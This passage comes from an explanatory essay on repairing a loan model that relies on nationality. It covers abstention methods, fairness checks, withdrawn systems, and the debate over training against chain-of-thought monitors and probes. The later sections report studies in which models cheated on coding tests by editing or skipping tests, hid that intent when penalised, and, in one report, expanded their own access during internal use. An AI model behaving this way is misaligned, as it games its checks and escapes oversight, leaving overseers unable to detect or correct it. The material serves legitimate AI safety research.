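It is less clear how far the effect extends. The same examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. In every model, though, deleting the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. A model that already considers cheating probably learns less from the reasoning and more from the honest answers. Azarbal and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the code without the reasoning, which would be the most direct test of their explanation. They also say this effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

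The result still matters for repairs that an operator judges by outputs alone. A lender might have its existing model write reasoning for thousands of old applications, keep the responses that reach the correct decision, and train on those. Every decision in the training data would be correct, but if the model often brought up nationality before setting it aside, training could make it bring up nationality more often, and in some of those cases nationality might affect the decision.

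Reading the reasoning before using it would catch the obvious examples, but not reasoning like the loan model's, which nationality influenced without being named as a factor. It would be safer to use reasoning written from applications that never included nationality or its known proxies, much as training a model to ignore cues uses reasoning written without the cue.

Only the decision can wrong an applicant, so no one would have grounds for complaint if the retrained model considered nationality in every case but never acted on it. But the lender has to predict decisions it hasn't seen yet, and in the coding experiment the honest answers in the training data poorly predicted what the model did next.

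## Declining to decide the affected cases

Showing that a repair has worked takes time, and applications keep arriving in the meantime. People who favour abstention argue that, until someone has shown that the repair works, the system shouldn't decide any case in which the bad reason may have settled the outcome. They would leave those cases to a person or to another process that doesn't use the feature. A lender can start doing this at once, even with a model whose internal workings it can't access, but picking out the right cases is hard.

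### Why confidence is the wrong trigger

Systems that abstain usually do so when their confidence is low, following a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. Suppose a wrong decision has a loss of 1 and passing a case to a person has a loss of c. If the more likely answer has probability p, deciding has an expected loss of 1 − p. The system should abstain when that is greater than c, which means when p is below 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the system decides only if p is above 0.8. If c is 0.5 or more, a system choosing between two answers never abstains, because p is always at least 0.5.

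The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. A bad reason makes this problem worse. A model trained on decisions that favoured Canadians learns to predict those decisions. It may give a Canadian a 99% chance of approval and be right according to its training data. The model is then least likely to abstain on the cases where nationality most strongly determines its prediction.

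Letting a language model choose when to abstain doesn't solve this. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions on which models had chosen "Unknown". Without that option, the models got about 66% of them right, compared with 50% for guessing. But when asked why they had abstained, the models gave the explanation that nobody could have answered the question in at least 94.6% of cases.

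A counterfactual test is a better trigger for abstaining. If the lender changes the nationality on an application and the decision flips, one of the two decisions must be wrong, because applicants who differ only in nationality should get the same answer. Without other evidence about which one is wrong, the original decision has about a 50% chance of being right, however confident the model was. Under Chow's rule, the model should then abstain whenever c is below 0.5.

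The number of cases sent to a person depends on how much the model relies on the feature. If changing nationality flips 4% of 1,000 decisions, a person decides 40 and the system decides the other 960. The model in the loan study followed nationality almost without exception, so nearly all 1,000 decisions would flip, and abstaining from them would amount to withdrawing the system.

### Rejecting predictions that look unfair

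In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) built a classifier that abstains when it is unsure or when its prediction looks unfair under a two-step check.

The first step searches the classifier's predictions for readable rules. Each rule describes a group, defined by ordinary features such as job and age, in which the usual prediction changes with sex or race. In one example, the classifier predicted a low income for 90% of women in their sixties who worked in sales, but for only 40% of other sales workers that age. The method keeps a rule only if the difference is statistically significant and most people outside the disadvantaged group get the opposite prediction. It also looks for rules that favour a reference group, such as white men.

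The second step, called situation testing, checks the individual. It finds the 10 white men in the training data who are most similar to that person and the 10 most similar people who aren't white men, then compares the share of each set with high incomes. If the shares differ by more than 30 percentage points, the method treats the prediction as unfair. The method's next step also depends on the classifier's confidence.

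| | Prediction looks fair | Prediction looks unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier is confident | Keep the prediction | Pass the case to a person |
| Classifier is unsure | Pass the case to a person | Reverse the prediction |

Lenders and colleagues reason that an unfair and uncertain prediction is probably wrong. In their main tests, they set the method to reverse such predictions only if there were too many unfair ones to leave undecided. A loan provider might prefer to switch reversals off, since they change a decision without anyone looking at it.

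The tests used US income data and Wisconsin court records, with the method set to leave 20% of cases undecided. The table shows the income results for two kinds of classifier. A "missed" person has a high income but was predicted to have a low one. The last column compares the best- and worst-served of six groups defined by sex and race.

| | Accuracy | White men missed | Black women missed | Largest gap between groups |
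|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, no abstention | 78% | 33% | 60% | 27 points |
| Random forest, abstains if unsure | 83% | 26% | 67% | 40 points |
| Random forest, abstains if unsure or unfair | 80% | 37% | 49% | 20 points |
| XGBoost, no abstention | 81% | 29% | 62% | 33 points |
| XGBoost, abstains if unsure | 87% | 20% | 80% | 65 points |
| XGBoost, abstains if unsure or unfair | 84% | 33% | 62% | 29 points |

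Abstaining only when unsure gave the highest accuracy but worsened the results for Black women. Adding the fairness checks lowered accuracy by about 3 points and narrowed the gaps, partly by missing more white men, probably because the checks also reject predictions that seem to favour them. With XGBoost, the final results for Black women were identical to their starting results. The figures for Black women are imprecise, with standard errors of about 7 to 11 points.

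The effect was weaker on the court records, where the task was to predict who would not reoffend. With a random forest, the gap between racial groups in the rate of wrong predictions that someone would reoffend fell from 14 points to 10, compared with 13 when the model abstained only when unsure. With XGBoost, the fairness checks made almost no difference. Lenders and colleagues think their test for unfairness was too strict. When they treated every case covered by a rule as unfair, the random forest's error rates became nearly equal across groups.

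Lenders and colleagues see the explanations as the method's main benefit. In one example, the classifier predicted low incomes for two Black women in their thirties who worked in management. Many of the white men compared with the first woman had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer might keep that prediction. The men compared with the second woman matched her on both, which gives a reviewer grounds to overrule the prediction. They did not test whether real reviewers would use the explanations this way.

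The lender could use this method alongside the counterfactual test. The rules compare outcomes between groups of real people, so they may reveal a proxy that the test would miss because it changes only the nationality on an application.

### Abstention can widen the gaps between groups

The classifier that abstained only when unsure did poorly for Black women, which fits a wider pattern. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets on which models take shortcuts, such as using gender to predict hair colour. Abstaining when unsure raised average accuracy on all five, but it helped the worst-served group less than the others or even harmed it. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, answering only the most confident half of cases raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group, but only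 from 65% to 75% for the worst. On hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more. Abstaining when unsure does not remove confident mistakes, and the models made many of theirs on these groups.

Newer models have similar problems. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) tested three models that classify images by comparing them with text descriptions. It applied one confidence threshold to all images, intending the models to answer about 80% of them. On bird photographs, with the usual confidence score, the share of images answered in the least-answered group was 13 to 22 points below the average. Another score cut this gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised overall error by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second dataset, the same change raised error in the worst-served setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. An operator therefore can't choose a score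 just because it worked well on other data.

The gaps don't always appear. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports on models that predict how students will answer questions. With a target abstention rate of 20%, the models abstained on 19 to 22% of cases for every gender. They abstained more often for students in Years 9 to 11 (22 to 29%) than for those in Years 5 to 8 (15 to 18%), which the study attributes to differences in difficulty. But in the benchmark *FairlyUncertain* (2024), methods that never abstained did best on five of the six fairness measures reported.

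Several methods can reduce the problem. Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group if they first trained the model to be about equally accurate for each, which requires knowing people's groups during training. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, adjust an already trained classifier to meet set limits on both unfairness and abstention, using only unlabelled data. Lenders and colleagues point out that this method handles only one sensitive feature with two values. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes abstaining only when there is enough evidence to reject both possible predictions, so that a small group doesn't face more abstentions merely because there is little data about it.

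Most of this evidence concerns abstention triggered by low confidence. The counterfactual trigger is more even-handed in one respect, because if changing "Canadian" to "American" flips a decision, so does changing it back, and the lender declines to decide either version of the application. The lender could still decline to decide more cases from one nationality if more of that nationality's applicants were close to the borderline, so it should count these cases by nationality.

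### Delay and the people who review

A case passed to a person usually takes longer, and a family waiting for a loan may lose the house they wanted to buy. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a model abstains because it is unsure, underrepresented groups more often face slow and inconsistent manual review. Under UK law, this could be indirect discrimination unless the lender can show that its abstention rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) warns that dishonest institutions could also use claims of uncertainty as cover for discrimination.

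Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the reviewer every prediction and put a yellow flag on the uncertain ones. This keeps everyone in the same process and preserves any useful information in the prediction. They say it is uncertain whether flags improve decisions in practice. Their argument also seems weaker when an audit has already found a bad reason. An uncertain prediction may still reflect income and expenses, but a prediction that changes with the applicant's nationality could push the reviewer towards the result the lender is trying to avoid.

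*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that gives some reason to doubt that warnings work. The researchers asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. One group received advice from an AI system that favoured men and Germans, with a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. A second group received advice from a system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received no advice.

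The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one. Those advised by the discriminatory system made choices that disadvantaged women and Italians. They often went against its advice, and even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Without advice, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair system reduced the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

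The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), likewise warns that adding a person doesn't by itself ensure better outcomes and shouldn't be used to deflect accountability. For the 40 cases in the example, the lender could at least hide both the model's recommendation and the applicant's nationality from the reviewer, though names and addresses could still reveal nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues always showed nationality, so their results don't indicate how well hiding both would work.

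### Bad reasons the audit missed

Neither the counterfactual test nor the rules can detect a reason that nobody thought to test. The method from Lenders and colleagues requires a list of sensitive features in advance, so a bank that checks only nationality will keep deciding cases that depend on age. Testing more features would increase the number of abstentions. If each of five features flipped a different 4% of decisions, 200 of every 1,000 applicants would have to wait for a person to decide their case.

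Another option is to reject a prediction when its explanation is poor, whatever the reason behind it. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) trained a system called REX to do this for feature attributions. REX learns from human ratings of example explanations and from automatic measures of whether each explanation is faithful and stable. To test it on human judgements alone, the researchers asked people who knew football to rate 1,050 explanations of a model's estimates of the chance that a shot would score. Five people rated each explanation.

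REX had a 64% chance of ranking a good explanation above a poor one. Ranking by the model's confidence in its prediction had a 46% chance, slightly worse than guessing, which again suggests that confidence is the wrong trigger for declining to decide. REX scored between 67% and 99% on five other datasets with simulated ratings.

A score of 64% is too low for a lender to rely on REX alone. People may also rate an explanation highly because it sounds sensible, and the loan model's financial arguments would probably pass. REX might be more useful for finding features to investigate. If it rejected many explanations that gave weight to an applicant's age, for example, the lender could add age to its counterfactual tests.

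### When the whole system has to stop

If the bad reason affects most decisions, or nobody can tell which ones it affects, the remaining option is to withdraw the system. In August 2020, after two campaign groups brought a legal challenge, the UK Home Office agreed to suspend a tool that rated visa applications green, amber or red, partly by nationality. According to the BBC's *Home Office drops 'racist' algorithm from visa decisions*, the groups said that applicants from red-rated countries waited longer and were much more likely to be refused, and that those refusals then helped keep their countries rated red. The Home Office did not accept the groups' description of the tool. Until it had a new system, it planned to sort applications using information about the applicant, such as previous travel, and to ignore nationality.

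Amsterdam withdrew a system after trying to repair it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The model did not use nationality, gender or age, but its first version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. After the city reweighted the training data, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at the same rate in the city's tests.

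The city next tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, while a person also reviewed each one. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. The city ended the pilot in November 2023. The case supports waiting for proof that a repaired system works before letting it decide, since this repair had looked successful until the city tested the model on new applicants.

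But the city went back to its caseworkers, and its own analysis had found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. A lender that withdraws its model could face the same problem. It can test its staff much as it tested the model, by giving different loan officers copies of an application that differ only in nationality.

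## Keeping the audit out of training

Amsterdam could tell that its repair had failed because it still had a test that the repair had not been designed to pass. A lender could easily lose that advantage. Once a probe or a reading of the chain of thought has shown that the model relies on nationality, the lender may want to use the same tool in training, penalising the model whenever the tool detects that reliance. Many AI safety researchers think this is a serious mistake. The model may learn to evade the tool while still relying on nationality, which would leave the lender with the original fault and no way to detect it. These researchers would rather keep the tool as a held-out check, meaning a test that plays no part in training or repairing the model.

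### A rule against training on the tool

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this argument in *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022), a long list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to be lethal. He writes that training against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" partly produces thoughts closer to what developers wanted and partly produces unwanted thoughts that are harder to detect. "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Interpretability is the ability to tell what a model is computing. He thinks losing it matters so much because an AI that understands its own situation could choose its visible behaviour to deceive people, so developers couldn't rely on watching what it does instead.

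In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule. An AI produces an output, X, by some method, M, and people analyse M with a technique, T. Developers should train only on X, never on M or T. For the loan model, X is the recommendation, M is the reasoning and internal activity behind it, and T is the probe or monitor used to examine them. Mowshowitz was commenting on experiments in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, where penalising a model's "bad thoughts" mostly led it to hide its intent. He thinks fooling a monitor is usually harder for a model to learn than behaving well, so it tends to appear later in training. If he is right, good early results from training against a monitor are weak evidence that it is safe to continue.

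The rule is harder to follow than it looks. If a developer reads the reasoning to find and close loopholes in training tasks, only the loopholes that show up in the reasoning get closed, and the rest may favour models that cheat without writing about it. OpenAI's researchers raised this possibility, though they had found no evidence of it. Companies also have commercial reasons to shape the reasoning. They want it fit to show because users like to see it, and they want it shorter because long reasoning costs money. Mowshowitz counts any use of a monitor's findings that affects any model as forbidden pressure.

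Taken literally, the rule would forbid several of the repairs already described. Verbalization fine-tuning and counterfactual simulation training both train on the chain of thought, and the gradient penalty from Ross and colleagues trains on an explanation. In the X-ray study by Viviano and colleagues, attribution maps often improved without the predictions improving, as Yudkowsky's argument would suggest. An ordinary counterfactual test compares only outputs, so the rule allows a lender to train on it, but the lender would still need fresh pairs of applications to check the result.

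### Throwing the model away

A developer that keeps its test out of training can still act on a failure by discarding the model and training another one differently. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises an example that Matt MacDermott gave in 2025 to show why this differs from penalising failures.

The developer has a list of training ideas, and one in ten produces an aligned model, meaning one with the aims its developers intended. The test correctly identifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. But a small change in weights can turn any misaligned model that fails the test into one that passes and is still misaligned. The table shows the outcomes for 1,000 models.

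| | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test kept for the end | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 50% |
| Failures penalised during training | About 100 of 100 | About 900 of 900 | About 10% |

With the test kept for the end, 180 models in 1,000 pass, so the developer needs 1 ÷ 0.18, or about 5.6, attempts on average. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule:

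odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models)

Here that is 1/9 × 0.9/0.1 = 1, or even odds. Penalising failures pushes both pass rates towards 100%, so their ratio approaches 1 and a pass carries no information. MacDermott considers the 10% likely but not certain, because nobody can be sure how a penalty will change the course of training.

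A held-out test helps little when few ideas produce an aligned model. If only 1% do and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, the odds go from 1/99 to 2/99, so a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Adding tests helps if their errors are independent. In the original example, a second test as good as the first would raise the chance from 50% to 90%, but getting a model that passes both would take about 11 attempts.

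The calculation also assumes that each idea succeeds or fails independently, but ideas from the same field that use similar methods will tend to fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first model fails and the second passes, the chance is only 10%, and after two failures and a pass it is about 1%, because each failure is evidence that the whole list is bad. So anyone judging a repaired model needs to know how many earlier versions failed the same test.

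Developers also try ideas similar to those that scored well. This gradually lets the test influence the training, though much less directly than a penalty does.

The example also favours the strict rule by assuming that the penalty does not make aligned models more common. If the penalty raised their share from 10% to 60%, the developer would be better off using it, even though every model would then pass the test, making it useless. Experiments are needed to find out whether penalties on internal activity can have this effect.

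### The case for training on internal readings

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, wants more of those experiments. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), he objects to treating the research as taboo. He doesn't recommend using model internals to train leading models, and he says he doesn't know whether that would do more good than harm.

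He argues that all training rewards some stand-in for what developers want. Developers routinely train on human ratings of answers, for example, even though a model can learn to exploit them. He sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid it on internal activity.

Internal readings may also capture things that behaviour can't, such as whether a model acted for the right reasons or behaved well only because it recognised a test. The lender could train two models that make identical decisions on every application in the training data, one by weighing income and the other by using postcodes that happen to track income. Rewarding correct decisions can't favour the first model over the second, but a reward based on their internal activity might.

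Nanda accepts that training will tend to push a model around any penalty, but thinks the danger depends on what else the model could do. Training generally favors whatever improves the score most easily. If the model can only score well by using the bad reason, the probe has to withstand every workaround that training could produce. But if an acceptable reason would work nearly as well, the probe only has to make the bad one slightly harder to use, which he says seems to have worked to some extent in concept ablation fine-tuning. The loan experiment is close to the worst case, because the reward depended on nationality and the applicants' finances were almost no help in earning it. Training on a real lender's repayment records would at least reward the model for considering income.

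A model that has learned to evade a simple probe might still be readable with a more complicated one, or with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Nanda is more worried about developers who retrain their probe regularly, say every 100 steps. If the probe stays fixed, they can probably train a new one afterwards that finds the concept again. Regular retraining lets each new probe detect the model's latest way of evading the last one, and the model may end up storing the concept in a form that no probe can read. He adds that, unfortunately, retraining probably also makes the method work better.

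He also questions how much the strict rule protects at present. He doesn't know of a lie detector based on internal activity that he would trust, and he regards the use of interpretability in safety assessments as experimental.

Bronson Schoen, replying to Nanda, said that the important thing is to keep some detector out of training. A developer that trains on a model's behaviour can still check its reasoning, and can check its internal activity if the reasoning becomes unreliable. A developer that trains on internal activity and then sees no more bad behaviour may only have hidden the problem, and has no other detector left to find it. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment, which he thinks puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

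Nanda answered that outsiders could easily run the experiments to show concealment, and that doing so is a high priority. That works for methods that companies publish, but outsiders can't test methods they don't know about. He had also been reassured that adding internal readings to a leading company's training system would be awkward. Another commenter estimated it would take a few days at most, and Nanda conceded that the simplest version, using a probe's score as a reward, would be only "fairly annoying".

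### The dispute over Goodfire

The argument became more heated because a company, Goodfire, had made this its business. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* sets out a plan, which it calls intentional design, to use interpretability to control what a model learns from each piece of training data.

Goodfire gives the example of training a model on maths solutions written in the voice of a pirate. The model gets better at maths but also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire splits the change that training would make to the model into components, labels them in ordinary language, and tries to keep the improvement in maths without the pirate voice. Deleting the pirate component fails because the model learns the same thing another way. The company says it has methods that avoid this by not working against the changes that training pushes towards, which it calls "not fighting backprop"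 (backpropagation is the procedure that calculates how each weight should change).

Goodfire used a probe for hallucinations (false statements) to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, but ran the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training could therefore change the text that the copy read, but not how the copy processed it. Goodfire reports that this reduced hallucinations and kept working over billions of tokens (word fragments) of training. More surprisingly, the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model's own activations. This is a counterexample to the claim that training on a probe always ruins it, although a hallucination is a different kind of target from a hidden reason that the reward favours.

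In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a discussion prompted by the essay, one critic replied that choosing between components would help only if people could identify and correctly interpret all of them. Because they can't, the critic argued, the pressure from training moves into the parts they don't understand. Another critic compared the plan to a clever design for a perpetual motion machine. The loan model partly supports the first objection. A lender could drop every component labelled "nationality", but nationality affected how much weight that model gave a $1,090 shortfall, so a component labelled "caution about debt" might still carry the bias.

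Steven Byrnes gave a more qualified answer in the same discussion, and expanded it in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. He agrees that the usual version of the technique deserves its bad reputation, but he thinks the human brain does something similar safely. People feel compassion when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so a reward in the brain must respond to the content of a belief. Yet most people don't learn to stop noticing their friends' suffering. As *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises his explanation, such rewards change what people want, while what they see and hear keeps correcting their beliefs. Nobody has shown how to separate the two in a language model, and Byrnes offered no opinion on Goodfire's methods.

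One commenter feared that Goodfire would sell these methods to the leading AI companies, and couldn't see how else its investors expected to profit. Nanda thought that would be a poor business plan and, having talked to the company, was fairly sure it wasn't Goodfire's main plan.

### Using some checks and reserving others

Goodfire itself suggests using some tools for training and others for a final test. Training needs tools that use little compute, so that they can run constantly. The final test happens once, so it can use slow, thorough tools, including AI agents that investigate a model at length. Goodfire admits that this works only if the two sets of tools differ enough. The most successful tools so far rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts, so they could all fail on a model that violates it.

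*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reaches a similar position, and tentatively favours training on some checks, perhaps many, if they are varied and reliable. The value of the reserved check depends on how far it shares the blind spots of the checks used in training. MacDermott's numbers show how quickly shared blind spots can weaken a test. Suppose the developer trains against one tool, which leaves the share of aligned models at 10%, and then applies a second tool that normally catches 90% of misaligned models. If the second tool is so similar to the first that it now catches only 20%, the chance that a passing model is aligned falls from 50% to about 11%.

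The same essay recommends other responses over a simple penalty. When a monitor catches a model cheating, developers can fix the task that allowed it, or work out what general principle the model broke and train it on that principle. John Wentworth, whose views the essay discusses, goes much further than Mowshowitz and objects even to training on ratings of outputs, because such training rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find.

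Two other proposals would soften the rule without dropping it. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* accepts Yudkowsky's point but notes that a method might remove a lot of misalignment while doing negligible damage to interpretability, and could then be worth using. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* would allow such training if the developer evaluates the model from before the training, trusts the new version no more than the old one, and makes both equally available. A lender could at least keep the old version so that auditors could compare it with the repaired one.

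In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it doesn't train directly against its audits or its monitoring of models in training and in use. When one of these finds a problem, staff build a small, fixed test that recreates it and compare possible fixes on that test. The training data for the fix comes from a source separate from both the test and the audit or monitoring that found the problem. After early versions of Mythos Preview took actions such as expanding their own access during internal use, the company added training tasks that penalised this behaviour and deliberately made them unlike its evaluations.

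The findings still influence training indirectly, as the company acknowledges, so this wouldn't satisfy Mowshowitz. But it seems a sensible model for a lender, which could reserve the applications that exposed the problem, write new ones for comparing repairs, and train on neither.

### Reasoning that reached the reward by accident

Anthropic broke its own rule, according to the same report. A technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and maths tasks. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic is unsure how much this changed the final model's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly had some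 effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

Letting a grader see a model's reasoning doesn't always put pressure on that reasoning. If the reward depends only on whether a spreadsheet has the right total, the reasoning isn't scored. But a grader that also considers general conduct might mark down a model for writing that it plans to cut a corner, much as the reward model in the study by Ferreira and colleagues marked down responses that admitted using the forbidden solutions.

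Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, were more concerned about Anthropic's procedures than about this model. They were glad that Anthropic had disclosed the error, but warned that if the company can't be confident that training is going as planned, outsiders can't trust its safety assessments, and that similar mistakes with more powerful systems could be fatal. According to the brokerage Webull, Anthropic estimated in an August 2026 report that reasoning had also leaked into rewards in at least 2.7% of episodes for two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and said it aimed to bring this below 0.1% with new controls.

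OpenAI made the same kind of mistake. It built a system to scan past training runs and found that graders could read the chain of thought during part of the training of several GPT-5 series models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this happened in 1.5% of the episodes in the affected stage. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, meaning how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning. Graders that saw the reasoning gave much the same rewards as graders that didn't, and the models' scores on a monitorability measure stayed fairly steady during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training without the error for GPT-5.4 Instant, though not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and got a similar score.

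Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI. The reviewer estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining doubt is about effects too small or too specific for these measurements to detect.

For example, GPT-5.4 Thinking might have mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader might have lowered the reward only in those. That would be 1.5% × 0.1%, or 15 episodes in every million. The average reward would hardly change, and the monitorability score might not change at all, but over a very long training run the model could still learn to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood puts the chance that training suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3%. The model's reasoning would probably still reveal an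 attempt to do something harmful, but there would be no earlier warning that it had such a goal.

Modern training runs are so large that it is hard to rule out that letting graders see a model's reasoning changed that reasoning. OpenAI's comparison of graders can't exclude the possibility that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of their scores, because two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree more often than that. The reviewer guesses that the whole run covered ten trillion tokens, in which case 1% of the affected 1.5% would be 1.5 billion tokens. In OpenAI's experiments, larger numbers of affected samples didn't noticeably change the reasoning. But those experiments looked at other properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and a rare admission of a bad goal might disappear faster.

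Redwood also criticises how much the conclusion depends on trusting OpenAI. After seeing a draft, OpenAI added answers to Redwood's main questions, but some of its reassurances still rest on unpublished evidence. A reader who suspected OpenAI of selecting favourable evidence would have no reason to be convinced. And Redwood warns against focusing only on accidental grading. Companies train new models partly on text from old ones, which can pass on misleading habits of reasoning, and rewarding only the final answers can change the reasoning too. Either might matter more than these accidents did.

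A developer can look for this kind of leak by running a counterfactual test on the grader, changing the reasoning while keeping the answer fixed to see whether the reward changes. A modest number of spot checks would often find a large leak. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, a random sample of 100 has a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one. For a leak that affects one episode in 10,000, the chance is about 1%, so a developer would need to check every type of training task before using it.

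## Whether a clean audit after the fix shows a changed decision

Suppose the lender repairs its model, repeats the audit and finds nothing. The model may have stopped using nationality, or it may still use nationality in a way the audit can no longer detect. How often the second happens is the main factual disagreement between people who would train against an audit tool and people who never would. Most of the evidence comes from programming tasks, where researchers can run extra tests on the code to check whether a model really solved the problem.

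### Penalising what the monitor flagged

The experiments that prompted Mowshowitz's rule began with a monitor that played no part in training. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for cheating while OpenAI trained what was then its most advanced reasoning model. That model had found ways to pass coding tasks without doing the work, either by ending the program before all the tests had run or by skipping tests. The researchers could find both afterwards with a simple text search, so they could work out how many cases the monitor had caught.

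| | Early exit | Skipped tests | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor reading only actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Monitor also reading the reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The researchers then trained a less advanced model on tasks where it could cheat by editing the tests, although the prompt prohibited this. A solution counted as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the originals. When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the model cheated more and more, but the cheating was explicit in its reasoning. By halfway through training, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught almost every case.

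In a second run, the model earned the reward only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. It solved more tasks honestly than the first model and cheated less, so the penalty changed some of its behaviour. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero.

A fall in flags can overstate how much the lender's decisions have changed. Suppose nationality determines 200 decisions and a monitor flags 190 of them. After the model is trained against the monitor, nationality determines 100 decisions and the monitor flags 1. The number of flags has fallen by more than 99%, but the number of people affected has only halved.

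The penalty worked well at first. Baker and colleagues also let each model retry a task up to 32 times until the monitor accepted a solution. Early in training, the penalised model produced more honest solutions than the unpenalised model and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating among its accepted solutions began to rise quickly, while the unpenalised model's rate stayed low. A developer could stop training before that point, but would need an independent measure of cheating to find it.

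The cheating in these experiments was simple, and the monitor couldn't see the model's actions. Baker and colleagues think a more complex cheat might be harder to carry out without explicit reasoning, though they expect this protection to weaken as models improve.

### Predicting when reasoning stops being informative

Other researchers had put pressure on a model's reasoning without making it less informative. In *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) try to explain why such pressure makes reasoning less informative in some cases but not others. They split the reward into one part that depends only on the final output and another that depends only on the text of the reasoning. They then ask whether reasoning that scores well could also accurately describe the work needed for a high-scoring output.

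The rewards for the output and the reasoning conflict if the model can't satisfy both and still describe what it is doing. This happens when the model can pass the tests only by cheating but is penalized for reasoning about cheating. The rewards are orthogonal if the model can satisfy both and still describe what it is doing, as when it is rewarded for reasoning in capital letters. They are aligned if earning the reward for reasoning also improves the output, as when the model is rewarded for sound steps in a logical derivation, which it has to reason well to write.

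Kaufmann and colleagues tested conflicting, orthogonal and aligned rewards on two tasks, inserting backdoors into code and tracking coin flips. A monitor's ability to learn from the reasoning fell sharply when the rewards conflicted, but stayed high when they were orthogonal or aligned. Conflicting rewards were also much harder to train on, which may explain why some earlier experiments found no damage.

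A lender could use these categories before starting a repair. If it trains the model to match old decisions that followed nationality and penalises any mention of nationality in the reasoning, the rewards are in conflict. If it keeps that penalty but trains on repayment records that income predicts well, the model can earn both rewards by reasoning about income. This fits Nanda's view that the danger depends on whether an acceptable reason would work nearly as well as the bad one.

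The framework assumes that the reasoning is informative to begin with, so it excludes some of the cases that matter most to the lender. The loan model's training didn't score the content of its reasoning, so there was no conflict of this kind, yet the model never gave nationality as a factor.

### Penalising only the output

A lender might not avoid the problem by leaving the reasoning unscored. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) found in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* that penalising outputs alone can also remove admissions from the reasoning. This could happen if the lender penalised only rejection letters that mention nationality, even though doing so would follow Mowshowitz's rule and avoid the accidental grading that Anthropic and OpenAI reported.

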